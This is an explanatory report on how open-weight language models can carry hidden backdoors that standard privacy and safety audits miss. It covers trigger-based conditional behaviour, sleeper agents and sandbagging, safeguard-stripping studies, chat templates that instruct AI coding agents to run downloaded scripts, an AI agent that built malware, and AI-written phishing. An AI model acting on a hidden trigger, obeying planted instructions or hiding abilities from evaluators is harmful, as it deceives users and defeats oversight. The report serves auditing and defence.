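# Hidden malicious capabilities in open-weight language models, and why standard audits can miss them

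## What does it mean to hide a capability in an open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Many are language models, which people use to build tools for drafting mail, summarising documents and writing software. Before publishing such a model, a developer could train it to have a hidden capability, which is a harmful skill that appears only under conditions the developer chose. The model would still behave well in every ordinary test.

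Suppose a firm downloads a model to help its staff draft emails, and in weeks of trials the model writes courteous, accurate ones. Under a condition the firm does not know about, however, the model would add a plausible request for a password to an email to a customer. This is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving up sensitive data. The firm ran its trials honestly and read the results correctly, but because the trials never triggered that condition, they gave the firm no information about this behavior.

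### What a developer publishes

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review with over 100 contributing experts, that developers train a network by feeding it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Unlike conventional software, which follows instructions that a programmer wrote, a trained model learns its behaviour from data, so no line in its file corresponds to an instruction such as "be polite to customers".

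Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage. It takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad base of knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model again, for example to adapt it to legal drafting or to a language with few speakers.

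A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and replace the model when something goes wrong. It loses most of this control when it publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI couldn't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because it cannot replace the copies people already have.

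There are still good reasons to publish a model's weights. A firm that runs its mail assistant on its own machines doesn't have to send customers' letters to a third party, and researchers without much money can study and improve a model they could not afford to train. Open-weight models are also strong enough that a skill hidden in one could be a strong one. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, puts the lag at only several months.

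An open-weight model is also less open than an open-source one. Developers usually publish the weights without the training code or data, as Bengio and colleagues point out. The missing data probably matters most for detecting concealment, since it would contain the examples that taught a model its hidden behaviour.

### Refused, untested, concealed

If the firm asks its assistant for a phishing letter, the assistant may well refuse. The refusal is evidence of how the model responds to a plain request, but very weak evidence of what it can do. According to the US standards agency, NIST (2025), pre-training gives a model many capabilities, some of them unwanted, and later training curbs the unwanted outputs without necessarily removing the ability behind them. People who have the weights can fine-tune the refusals away, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models modified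 for this purpose. But refusing doesn't hide a capability, because a competent evaluator who sees the refusal assumes that the skill is there.

A skill can also go unnoticed because nobody has tested for it. For example, a model might write very persuasive phishing emails in Icelandic when no one on the test team reads Icelandic. Bengio and colleagues use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about how the training went, so the developer may not know about them either. The remedy is better elicitation, which means prompting or fine-tuning a model to bring out the most it can do. A low score caused by poor elicitation looks the same as one caused by a lack of skill.

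A capability is hidden, rather than merely untested, when the developer knows about it and has arranged for the tests to miss it. The difference lies in the model's history, and an evaluator cannot see it in the transcripts, because a model with a hidden capability may give the same answers on every test run so far as a model with an untested one. More tests of more kinds will usually help testers find a capability that was merely overlooked, but a developer who hid one may have anticipated which tests they would run.

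Hiding a capability differs from sandbagging, which Bengio and colleagues define in their glossary as behaviour in which a model performs below its capabilities on evaluations, potentially to avoid further scrutiny. A model can sandbag under that definition without anyone having intended it to, whereas a hidden capability, as defined above, is one that a person meant to hide.

### The backdoor as a conditional policy

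The best-studied form of concealment is the backdoor: a behaviour that someone has deliberately planted in a model and that appears only when a chosen condition holds. The condition, which might be a phrase or a date, is the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, write the idea down as a conditional policy:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

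Here *x* is the input, *y* is a possible output, *T* is the trigger and θ stands for the weights. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers and draws one of them, so the same request can produce two different letters. If the input contains the trigger, the model draws its answer from the target distribution, *t*. Otherwise, it draws from the baseline distribution, *b*.

For the mail assistant, the baseline distribution contains all the courteous letters that the firm saw in its trials. The target distribution contains letters that ask for passwords. An audit, meaning a structured examination of a model by someone who wants to know whether it is safe to use or release, samples only the baseline for as long as none of its inputs contains *T*. The baseline can be as good as the developer cares to make it. (Bengio and colleagues use "audit" more narrowly, for a formal review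 against standards or procedures.)

Both lines of the formula use the same θ, so one set of weights produces both the good and the bad behaviour. The condition that separates them depends only on the input. A date, for example, can act as a trigger only if it appears in the text the model receives, such as in the header of a message the assistant is answering.

The target behaviour in the formula doesn't have to be harmful, so researchers can plant a known, harmless behaviour in a test model and try detection methods on it. The test models in *LLM Forensics* (2026) come in two sizes, with one and eight billion parameters, and continue an English text in French or German when a fixed sequence is present. These models have a backdoor, but it would be odd to call writing in French or German a hidden capability, because it is an ordinary skill and the researchers planted only the switch that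 triggers it.

Phishing is similar to the French case. A model that can write a good payment reminder has most of the skill it needs to write a fraudulent one, and an auditor could confirm this in an afternoon. The mail assistant's developer would mainly be hiding the conditions under which the assistant writes a fraudulent reminder without anyone at the firm having asked. For a rarer skill, such as finding flaws in software, the developer might want to hide the ability itself, and then the target distribution would contain competent work where the baseline contains mediocre work. The formula covers both cases, but an evaluator should still distinguish them, because measuring a model's skill could expose a hidden ability but would reveal very little about when the model will misuse an ability it is known to have.

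Real backdoors are also less predictable than the two lines suggest. A planted behaviour may not always appear when its trigger is present, and how often it does is called the activation rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that an altered or partial trigger often sets off the behaviour, to a degree that varies between models. Many researchers call a model with a backdoor a "sleeper agent", after a 2024 experiment in which standard safety training failed to remove such behaviours.

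### Behaviour in the weights and code in the file

A hidden capability is a separate danger from a computer virus, which is what people tend to think of when they hear that a downloaded model could be dangerous. A Microsoft blog post, which accompanied the paper by Bullwinkel and colleagues and announced a scanner for backdoors, divides a language model into weights and the code that uses them to produce answers. An attacker can tamper with either. Malicious code hidden in a model file can run as soon as a user loads the model, before the model produces any text. This is a familiar type of malware, and the familiar defences apply. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models, scans every file in its repositories for malware each time a user uploads a change, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, and warns visitors about files that fail.

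A malware scanner won't find a backdoor in a model's weights, because the file contains the tables of numbers it should and the code that reads them works as intended. The model produces a phishing letter through the same arithmetic as a polite one. A clean scan is therefore decent evidence that loading the mail assistant will not infect the firm's computers, but it is not evidence about what the assistant will write. NIST similarly says that scanning model files helps with some supply chain risks, but that detecting a poisoned model requires new methods.

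Organizations use the term "model poisoning" differently. Microsoft reserves it for behaviour that an attacker trains into the weights, while NIST, in its discussion of supply chains, also uses it when a supplier adds malicious code to a model. A vendor who promises to check for "poisoned models" could mean either.

### Who could plant a behaviour

The original developer controls the model's pre-training text, fine-tuning examples and final parameters, as well as what the public learns about them. A developer under suspicion is the hardest party for an auditor to deal with, because it holds most of the evidence about how the model was made.

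A later fine-tuner starts from weights that someone else published. It has no control over pre-training, but it chooses its own training examples, controls the parameters of its version, and can upload that version for others. NIST calls the power to change parameters "model control" and lists openly accessible weights as one way to get it. According to Casper and colleagues, open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, frequently across several jurisdictions, which gives a single actor more chances to introduce a backdoor and makes it harder to work out afterwards who was responsible. The firm's mail assistant may carry a famous developer's name even though someone unknown to the firm has since changed how it behaves.

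Someone who contaminates training data controls far less. Developers collect much of their text from the public web, and an outsider may manage to get some material into the collection. NIST calls this "training data control". The outsider does not change the parameters directly or choose the training method, and cannot be sure that the material will survive the developer's filters. But the outsider needs no access to the developer, and according to NIST a relatively small portion of the dataset may be enough.

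In that last case the developer is a victim and publishes the backdoored model in good faith. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a user can include poisoned data in a training set by accident. An auditor who finds a backdoor therefore still doesn't know who put it there, and a model may contain one even if its developer sincerely says it planted nothing.

### What an auditor can see

An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. An auditor with white-box access can also read the model's weights and its internal activity, which is the numbers the network computes while producing an answer. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access, which gives them an advantage over customers of a closed model.

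Researchers disagree about how much black-box access is worth. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum that auditors should have, partly because an auditor can query an AI system repeatedly and the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. But this is true only for the inputs the auditor tries, so it doesn't help detect a conditional policy whose harmful behavior appears only on other inputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that serious audits need white-box access and what it calls outside-the-box access: documentation, code, training data, details of how the model is deployed, and the developer's own test results.

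Open weights do not supply the second item on that wish list, the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that even white-box auditors typically do not get it. NIST defines a white-box attacker as someone who knows the training data, and puts someone who has the parameters but not the data in an intermediate category, grey-box. By that standard, the firm with its downloaded mail assistant has grey-box access, because it can inspect all the model's parameters but has no record of how training produced them.

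### How researchers score a detector

With white-box access, researchers can use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, to detect, for instance, when a backdoor is active. They evaluate a probe or any other detector by running it on test models and clean models and counting its errors. The false-positive rate is the share of clean models, or of harmless actions, that the detector wrongly flags.

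Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, so the user has to choose a threshold at which to flag a model. A lower threshold catches more backdoored models but also flags more clean ones. ROC-AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

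The convenience has a drawback, because a user has to use a single threshold and backdoored models are presumably rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hosting site checks 100,000 models, ten of which have a backdoor, and that its detector catches all ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The detector would flag about 1,010 models, of which roughly 1,000 are clean.

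## Has it happened, and who would gain from it?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of someone planting malicious behaviour in the weights of a widely used open-weight model. Reports of "poisoned" and "backdoored" models are common, but most describe malware packed into a model's files, a researcher's demonstration, or an unexplained difference in output.

### Malware in the files

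Criminals already use model-sharing sites to attack people. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, which found five malicious models with 2,428 downloads in total. The "victims" in the title are downloads, which are not the same as infections because one person can download a model twice and another may never run it.

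Two of the five files had a Windows trojan attached after the weights. This kind of program gives an outsider control of a computer. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the trojan went unused until 26 November, when the publisher changed the models' chat template, a small script that the user's software applies to every prompt. The models then began each reply with a command that would unpack and start the trojan. The other three models' templates contained instructions for AI coding agents to download and run a script when the user asked a certain kind of question.

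To a user, this would look a lot like a backdoor, but anyone who opened the template could read the malicious instructions in it. An auditor who chatted with the two trojan-carrying models on 25 November would have seen nothing wrong, and their verdict would have been out of date a day later.

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) relays findings by the security firm JFrog about a case from the same week, in which a fake Llama model's files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. An AI agent had built the malware and published its own keys while testing it on its own machine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

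### Demonstrations

Researchers have shown several times that they can plant a behaviour in a model's weights, and it isn't expensive. *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* describes a researcher who put a backdoor into an open-weight model for less than $100. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* covered a similar demonstration, in which Microsoft researchers put a backdoor into a model that runs an AI agent. So cost is a poor explanation for the lack of confirmed attacks.

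People sometimes count demonstrations as attacks. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a security company's blog post, says of backdoored models that "it has already happened in the wild". Its example is PoisonGPT, a model on a public site that looked just like the genuine one but inserted falsehoods into its answers. The phrase has some basis, because the upload was real and strangers could have downloaded the model. But AISLE itself calls PoisonGPT a demonstration, and it is not evidence that anyone has used the technique to do harm.

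### The DeepSeek code study

The closest to a real case is that of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The US security company CrowdStrike tested whether the model writes worse code for some customers than for others (*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, 2025). CrowdStrike ran the published weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the results.

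The researchers took 50 programming tasks and added a few irrelevant words about who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". Each task had 121 variations, and each model attempted every variation five times, giving 30,250 responses per model. Another language model then rated how secure each program was. A person rated 85 of the programs on the same scale, and compared with those ratings, the language model was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

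DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time when no extra words were added to the prompt, and 27.2 per cent of the time when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50 per cent, although 43 per cent is closer. Each variation of the prompt received 250 responses, so 68 of the Tibet programs were vulnerable, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the baseline rate. Part of that difference may be luck, because the Tibet result was picked from 121 variations. The more persuasive evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all made the code significantly less secure.

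The refusals are much harder to explain by chance. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In the refused cases, the model would plan the program in detail in the reasoning it writes before answering, then decline in a single sentence. Since there was no outside filter, CrowdStrike concluded that this behaviour must be in the weights.

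This is a widely used model whose behaviour changes under a condition that most tests would never include. There is no evidence that anyone intended the insecure code. CrowdStrike says it cannot determine the cause and thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write such code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules requiring AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and that the model learned to associate certain groups with bad things in general. Researchers call this kind of unintended side effect emergent misalignment. The explanation is a guess, but it fits both the refusals and the insecure code without assuming sabotage.

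Official records don't settle the matter either. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) classes an earlier CrowdStrike result as an AI incident because flawed code can cause harm. That classification doesn't address whether the flaws were intentional. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary of US government tests, criticises weak safeguards and political bias but does not allege a planted backdoor.

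### What the silence is worth

Most users would never see a hidden behaviour that works as planned, so they would have nothing to report, and a user who did see it would probably blame something more familiar. If the mail assistant asked a customer for a password, the firm might suspect that someone had broken into its email account. Insecure code would be noticed even less, because DeepSeek-R1 writes it about one time in five anyway. A malware scan can cover three million repositories without testing how any of the models behave.

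Bayes' rule gives a sense of how little the silence should change anyone's mind. Let *H* be the hypothesis that at least one widely used model has a malicious behaviour planted in its weights, and let *S* be the absence of any confirmed case:

$$\frac{P(H \mid S)}{P(\neg H \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

If no such model exists, silence is almost certain, so the denominator of the middle fraction is close to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that such a behaviour would have a 90 per cent chance of going unconfirmed. The silence then multiplies the odds of *H* by 0.9, so someone who was 20 per cent confident in *H* should now be about 18 per cent confident.

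The public record is decent evidence against crude backdoors that activate often, because people would notice within days if a popular mail assistant asked every tenth customer for a password. It is very weak evidence against a backdoor aimed at a few targets.

Cryptography offers a precedent. A research post by Origin recounts the history of Dual EC, a standard method for generating random numbers that contained constants nobody could justify. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, showed that whoever chose those constants could have built in a backdoor. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 gave the first sign that someone had done so. Reuters then reported that the security company RSA had taken $10 million to make the method the default in one of its products. NIST withdrew the method in 2014, after it had been in trusted products for about seven years.

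Origin notes that none of this is definitively confirmed. Investigators had an unusual advantage in this case because experts had publicly identified the exact component to worry about, yet it still took a leak to turn a possibility into a serious suspicion. Someone who suspects an open-weight model has billions of weights to examine, usually without such a tip.

### Why hide what anyone can unlock?

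A sceptic could still doubt that anyone would hide a malicious capability in an open-weight model, because people who want a model to help with a crime can remove its refusals and use it openly.

There is good evidence for this objection. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried to strip the safeguards from 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench*, a study led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each model and searched through 40 settings for each pairing of model and tampering method. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests.

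They also required the tampered model to stay useful, so its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, could fall by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, a tampered model can look dangerous when it is merely broken. When the researchers maximised harmful compliance alone, the MMLU-Pro score of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, fell from 59 to 18 per cent.

Even with the limit, every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering. For the ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters, the worst scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Five of the 21 models were versions of a Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist tampering, and most of them did little better than the original. Only one lowered the worst score noticeably, by 0.12, and it had lost much of its ability before any tampering, scoring about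 0.18 on MMLU-Pro against 0.45 for the original. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safeguards, so a firm that trains a mail assistant to write in its house style could weaken the assistant's refusals.

"Leading" is a generous description of the 21 models in the University of Waterloo's press release, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. None has more than eight billion parameters. Several are base models, which have had little or no training to refuse requests. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any tampering, so it had little safeguard to lose. Still, being larger doesn't seem to protect a model. In a smaller follow-up by Hossain and colleagues, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters reached 0.88 and 0.93.

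An earlier study looked at how much knowledge becomes available once the refusals are gone. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, which are old by now. They estimated a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as a product:

$$\text{effective dangerous capability} = \text{accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}$$

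Accuracy is how often the model correctly answers multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons and cyberattacks. The questions are harmless, so models rarely refuse them. The compliance rate is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance rate changes when someone removes the safeguards. For example, a model with 80 per cent accuracy that complies with 5 per cent of requests scores 0.04. If it complies with 90 per cent after tampering, it scores 0.72, and the gap is 0.68.

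The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests, and those stripped of safeguards with up to 95 per cent. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, which on the biology questions rose from about 55 per cent in the smallest Llama model to about 85 per cent in the largest. The gap between the original and stripped models in the product of compliance and accuracy therefore grew with model size. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this product is only a rough measure, because a model that does well on harmless questions may do worse on dangerous ones. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions, typically by 10 to 30 percentage points.

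Most criminals don't have to do this work themselves. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 that were openly labeled as having had their safeguards removed. Some people who look for such models become victims themselves, since all five malicious models in Düzgün's scan were advertised as "uncensored".

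### How well AI-written phishing works

The skill in the mail assistant example isn't scarce either. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence on how AI-written phishing affects real people. The researchers ran a field experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular security training. The employees knew test emails were coming, but not when. Open-weight models running on the researchers' own machines wrote the personalised emails, using public information about each recipient.

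| Type of email | Sent | Delivered | Clicked | Reported click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised, written by AI | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personalised, written by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The 10.0 per cent is a share of emails sent, whereas the other rates are shares of emails delivered. The click rate for the personalised AI emails was 10.4 per cent of those delivered.

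AI personalisation probably raises the click rate by less than Czybik and colleagues say. They report that it almost triples the rate, but personalised emails could go only to people with public information online, and most of the generic emails went to people without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to small groups of employees with public profiles, about 600 people in total, and between 3.3 and 7.6 per cent of each group clicked. Among similar people, then, personalisation probably comes closer to doubling the click rate.

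A senior researcher with phishing expertise did much better than the models, but took 11 hours and 40 minutes to produce 100 emails. The AI emails cost about three cents each. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where some of the team work, argues that the true danger is greater than the results suggest because the models were simple and the employees had received a warning and training. That is plausible, and models have improved since. But the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through, which real criminals can't rely on.

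*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026) reports a smaller experiment, using models from 2024, in which AI did as well as human experts. Fully AI-written emails and emails by human experts each drew clicks from 54 per cent of recipients, compared with 56 per cent when a person helped the AI and 12 per cent for ordinary scam emails. There were only 101 participants across the four groups, so each percentage rests on around 25 people, and the gap between 54 and 56 per cent is less than one person. The German experiment is better evidence about what would happen in a large organisation. Both experiments support the modest conclusion that even AI models that are no longer current can write phishing emails that work on a meaningful share of people.

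### What concealment adds

The sceptic is right that a criminal who runs the model himself gains almost nothing from concealment. The criminal can download a model with its safeguards already removed, and as its only user he has no reason to hide its abilities.

Concealment is useful when whoever would benefit from the harmful behaviour needs someone else to use, host or approve the model. The firm with the mail assistant would never knowingly install a model that asks its customers for passwords. If it installed one unknowingly, the phishing email would come from a company the customer already deals with, in the middle of a real conversation. The emails in the German experiment came from outside senders and still fooled about one recipient in ten. Nobody seems to have measured how many people a phishing email from a trusted assistant would fool, but it would be surprising if it fooled fewer.

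Attackers have more to gain from software. CrowdStrike cites a figure that up to 90 per cent of developers used AI coding tools in 2025, often with access to valuable source code. A publisher whose model occasionally wrote insecure programs for chosen customers could gain a way into their systems and plausibly call each flaw a mistake.

Publishers currently gain less from deceiving a model host. Hugging Face removed one model that its publisher had marketed for cyberattacks, but according to Stokel-Walker many other models without safeguards remain on the site. Publishers have little reason to hide a capability that the host tolerates, though stricter enforcement would give them more reason to do so.

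Developers may also have a reason to deceive regulators. If a developer can release a model only after showing that it lacks some dangerous ability, a low test score is worth money, so the developer has a reason to hide the ability itself as well as the conditions for its misuse. This motive gets stronger as more depends on the test.

A publisher also has reasons not to plant a backdoor. It cannot recall the weights, so every copy remains as evidence for anyone who later develops a better detection method. A famous developer would risk its whole business, though an anonymous account that uploads a modified version risks very little. The publisher can't choose who downloads the model or be sure that the trigger will ever reach it. Someone else might take over the backdoor. In the random-number case, according to Origin, an unknown party replaced a secret constant in Juniper's firewalls in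 2012 and exploited the existing weakness itself.

Ordinary thieves have easier options than a backdoor in the weights, which may be why the attackers of November 2026 put malware in the files and templates and left the weights alone. A backdoor in the weights makes more sense for a patient attacker with a particular target, or for a government that can put pressure on a developer. This argument is based on incentives, and there are no confirmed cases to check it against.

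## What do standard privacy and safety audits test?

The firm with the mail assistant would probably find two kinds of audit if it looked for evidence that its model was safe. Privacy audits measure how much a model reveals about its training data. Safety audits measure how well it performs dangerous tasks, how readily it refuses them and how easily outsiders can manipulate it. A model with a hidden capability could pass both even if the auditors made no mistakes.

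### Was this record in the training data?

Training text can contain private letters, medical notes and card numbers, and models memorise some of it. Membership inference means trying to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. If the training set came from a clinic's letters to its patients, confirming that a person's letter was in it reveals that they were a patient there.

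Attempts to tell whether a model trained on a given text usually rely on the model's loss, which is low when the model predicts the text well. Loss tends to be lower on texts the model trained on, but it is also low on texts that any model would predict easily, such as "thank you for your email".

To separate the two, an auditor can train reference models of the same design on different random samples of the data, so that only some saw the record. The auditor then compares the tested model's loss on the record with the losses in each group and decides which group it resembles more. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models to test how well this works, and used 128 reference models for most of their tests.

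The method can identify training records, but not very well. For models trained in the usual way, with one pass through a dataset matched to the model's size, the best ROC-AUC was 0.699. Given a training record and one the model wasn't trained on, the method would therefore pick the training record about 70 per cent of the time. Repetition made records easier to identify. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

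Methods without reference models need less computation but do worse. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports results close to chance, with no score above 0.6 outside one collection of computer code. According to *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026), one difficulty is that texts inside and outside a huge training set overlap so much. Some earlier studies reported scores around 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues point out that these compared older texts with ones written after the model's training ended. A method could do well on that comparison by detecting which texts were newer.

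### Can the model recite it?

Extraction is a more direct test. The auditor takes a passage from the training data, gives the model the first part and checks whether it reproduces the rest. Each part is usually 50 tokens long, where a token is a word or a fragment of one.

A model draws its answers at random, so a single attempt may miss a passage that it would recite on the next. An auditor with the weights can avoid this problem by calculating the probability of the exact continuation. For a passage *z* with a prefix of *a* tokens and a continuation of *j* tokens, it is

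$$p_z = \prod_{t=a+1}^{a+j} \Pr(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

The probability of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If the model gave every token in a 50-token continuation a 90 per cent chance, it would produce the whole continuation only about 0.5 per cent of the time. Even a 0.5 per cent probability is therefore good evidence of memorisation. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

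They applied this test to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, moving through each book ten characters at a time. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that the researchers recovered a nearly perfect copy from the first few words of the first chapter.

A model can also guess a continuation it never saw, particularly a short one. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) compares 5,000 passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 similar passages from outside it. The model got the next token right for 65 per cent of the training passages and 58 per cent of the others, so a correct token was almost no evidence of memorisation. It got 50-token continuations right for 37 of the training passages (0.74 per cent) and one of the others (0.02 per cent).

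Google publishes extraction results with its open-weight Gemma models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) says that those models memorised much less long text than their predecessors, and that the team saw no personal information in the text they reproduced. These results are useful to someone whose letters may be in the training data, but not much use to the firm with the mail assistant, because extraction tests detect copied text and a newly composed phishing email contains none.

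### Planted secrets

Developers can also plant a secret, called a canary, in the training data and measure how much of it the model memorizes. In *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), the researchers added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small set of news articles and trained a model on the result. When they ranked every version of the sentence, one for each nine-digit number, by the probability the model assigned it, the planted version came first.

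Their measure of memorisation is called exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 \text{rank}$$

Here |*R*| is the number of secrets the developer could have planted, and the rank is the position of the real one. With a billion possible secrets, one ranked first has an exposure of about 30, and one ranked thousandth has an exposure of about 20. A secret in the middle of the list has an exposure of 1, as expected if the model has learned nothing. Each extra point halves the number of guesses needed to find the secret by trying the most likely ones first.

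Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google feature that completes sentences in emails and was trained on the mail of millions of users. A phrase that appeared once in a billion training sequences left no measurable trace. When the researchers inserted a phrase 10,000 times, its exposure reached only 10, meaning the model gave it about a thousand times the probability of a random alternative but was still very unlikely to write it.

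A high exposure doesn't mean the model will output the secret. In the nine-digit example, the model's most likely first digit was 0, although the planted number began with 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) therefore separately measures whether the model produces the planted code.

Auditors still use canaries, but they now pay more attention to comparison groups. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) inserted 3,000 canaries into the training data and held back another 3,000 of the same type. They had a language model write the canaries at a setting meant to make the text unusual enough to stand out but still readable.

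A canary is rather like a backdoor, since someone plants it on purpose and a particular opening can bring it out. But the developer who plants a canary knows the opening and the secret, and only has to measure how strongly the model connects them. An auditor looking for someone else's backdoor knows neither. If the auditor had the examples that taught the behaviour, an extraction test might well bring it out, but by then it would be simpler to read the examples. (Bullwinkel and colleagues do use memorised text to look for triggers, but this isn't part of a standard privacy audit.)

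### Checking a mathematical promise

Some developers promise that no single record can have much influence on the finished model. Differential privacy makes this promise precise. Let *A* be any result that an attacker might observe. Training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any one record,

$$P(A \mid \text{record included}) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(A \mid \text{record left out}) + \delta$$

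and the same holds with the two cases swapped. A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. As NIST explains, the method works by adding random noise, and noise applied in the wrong way can put privacy at risk or make the data less useful. A developer could therefore have a correct proof and a faulty program, and *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) describes the purpose of these audits as checking how far the program lives up to the proof.

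The check uses membership inference. If δ is small enough to ignore, the promise means that an attacker's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, as Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, explains. An auditor can turn this around:

$$\varepsilon \ge \ln \frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}}$$

Suppose an auditor inserts 100 canaries and holds back another 100, then correctly flags 50 of the inserted canaries and wrongly flags one of those held back. The formula gives ln(50), or about 3.9. If the developer had promised an ε of 2, this result would suggest that the model didn't meet that guarantee.

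But one false positive in 100 is too few to estimate the rate reliably. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) therefore uses a cautious low estimate of the true-positive rate and a cautious high estimate of the false-positive rate. With 95 per cent limits on each, these would be about 41 and 4.7 per cent, and the bound would fall to roughly 2.2. The auditor would still have reason to suspect a fault, but the evidence would be much weaker.

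The audit can only show that the model leaks at least a certain amount. A weak attack gives a low estimate whether or not the model is private, so confidence in the model's privacy comes mainly from the proof.

*VaultGemma* (2025) shows about the best result a privacy audit can give. Google trained this one-billion-parameter open-weight model with differential privacy from the start and guaranteed an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team then tried to extract about a million passages from the training data and detected no exact or approximate memorisation. They had detected memorisation in every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy. Differential privacy also reduced the model's general performance, which was comparable to that of models about five years older.

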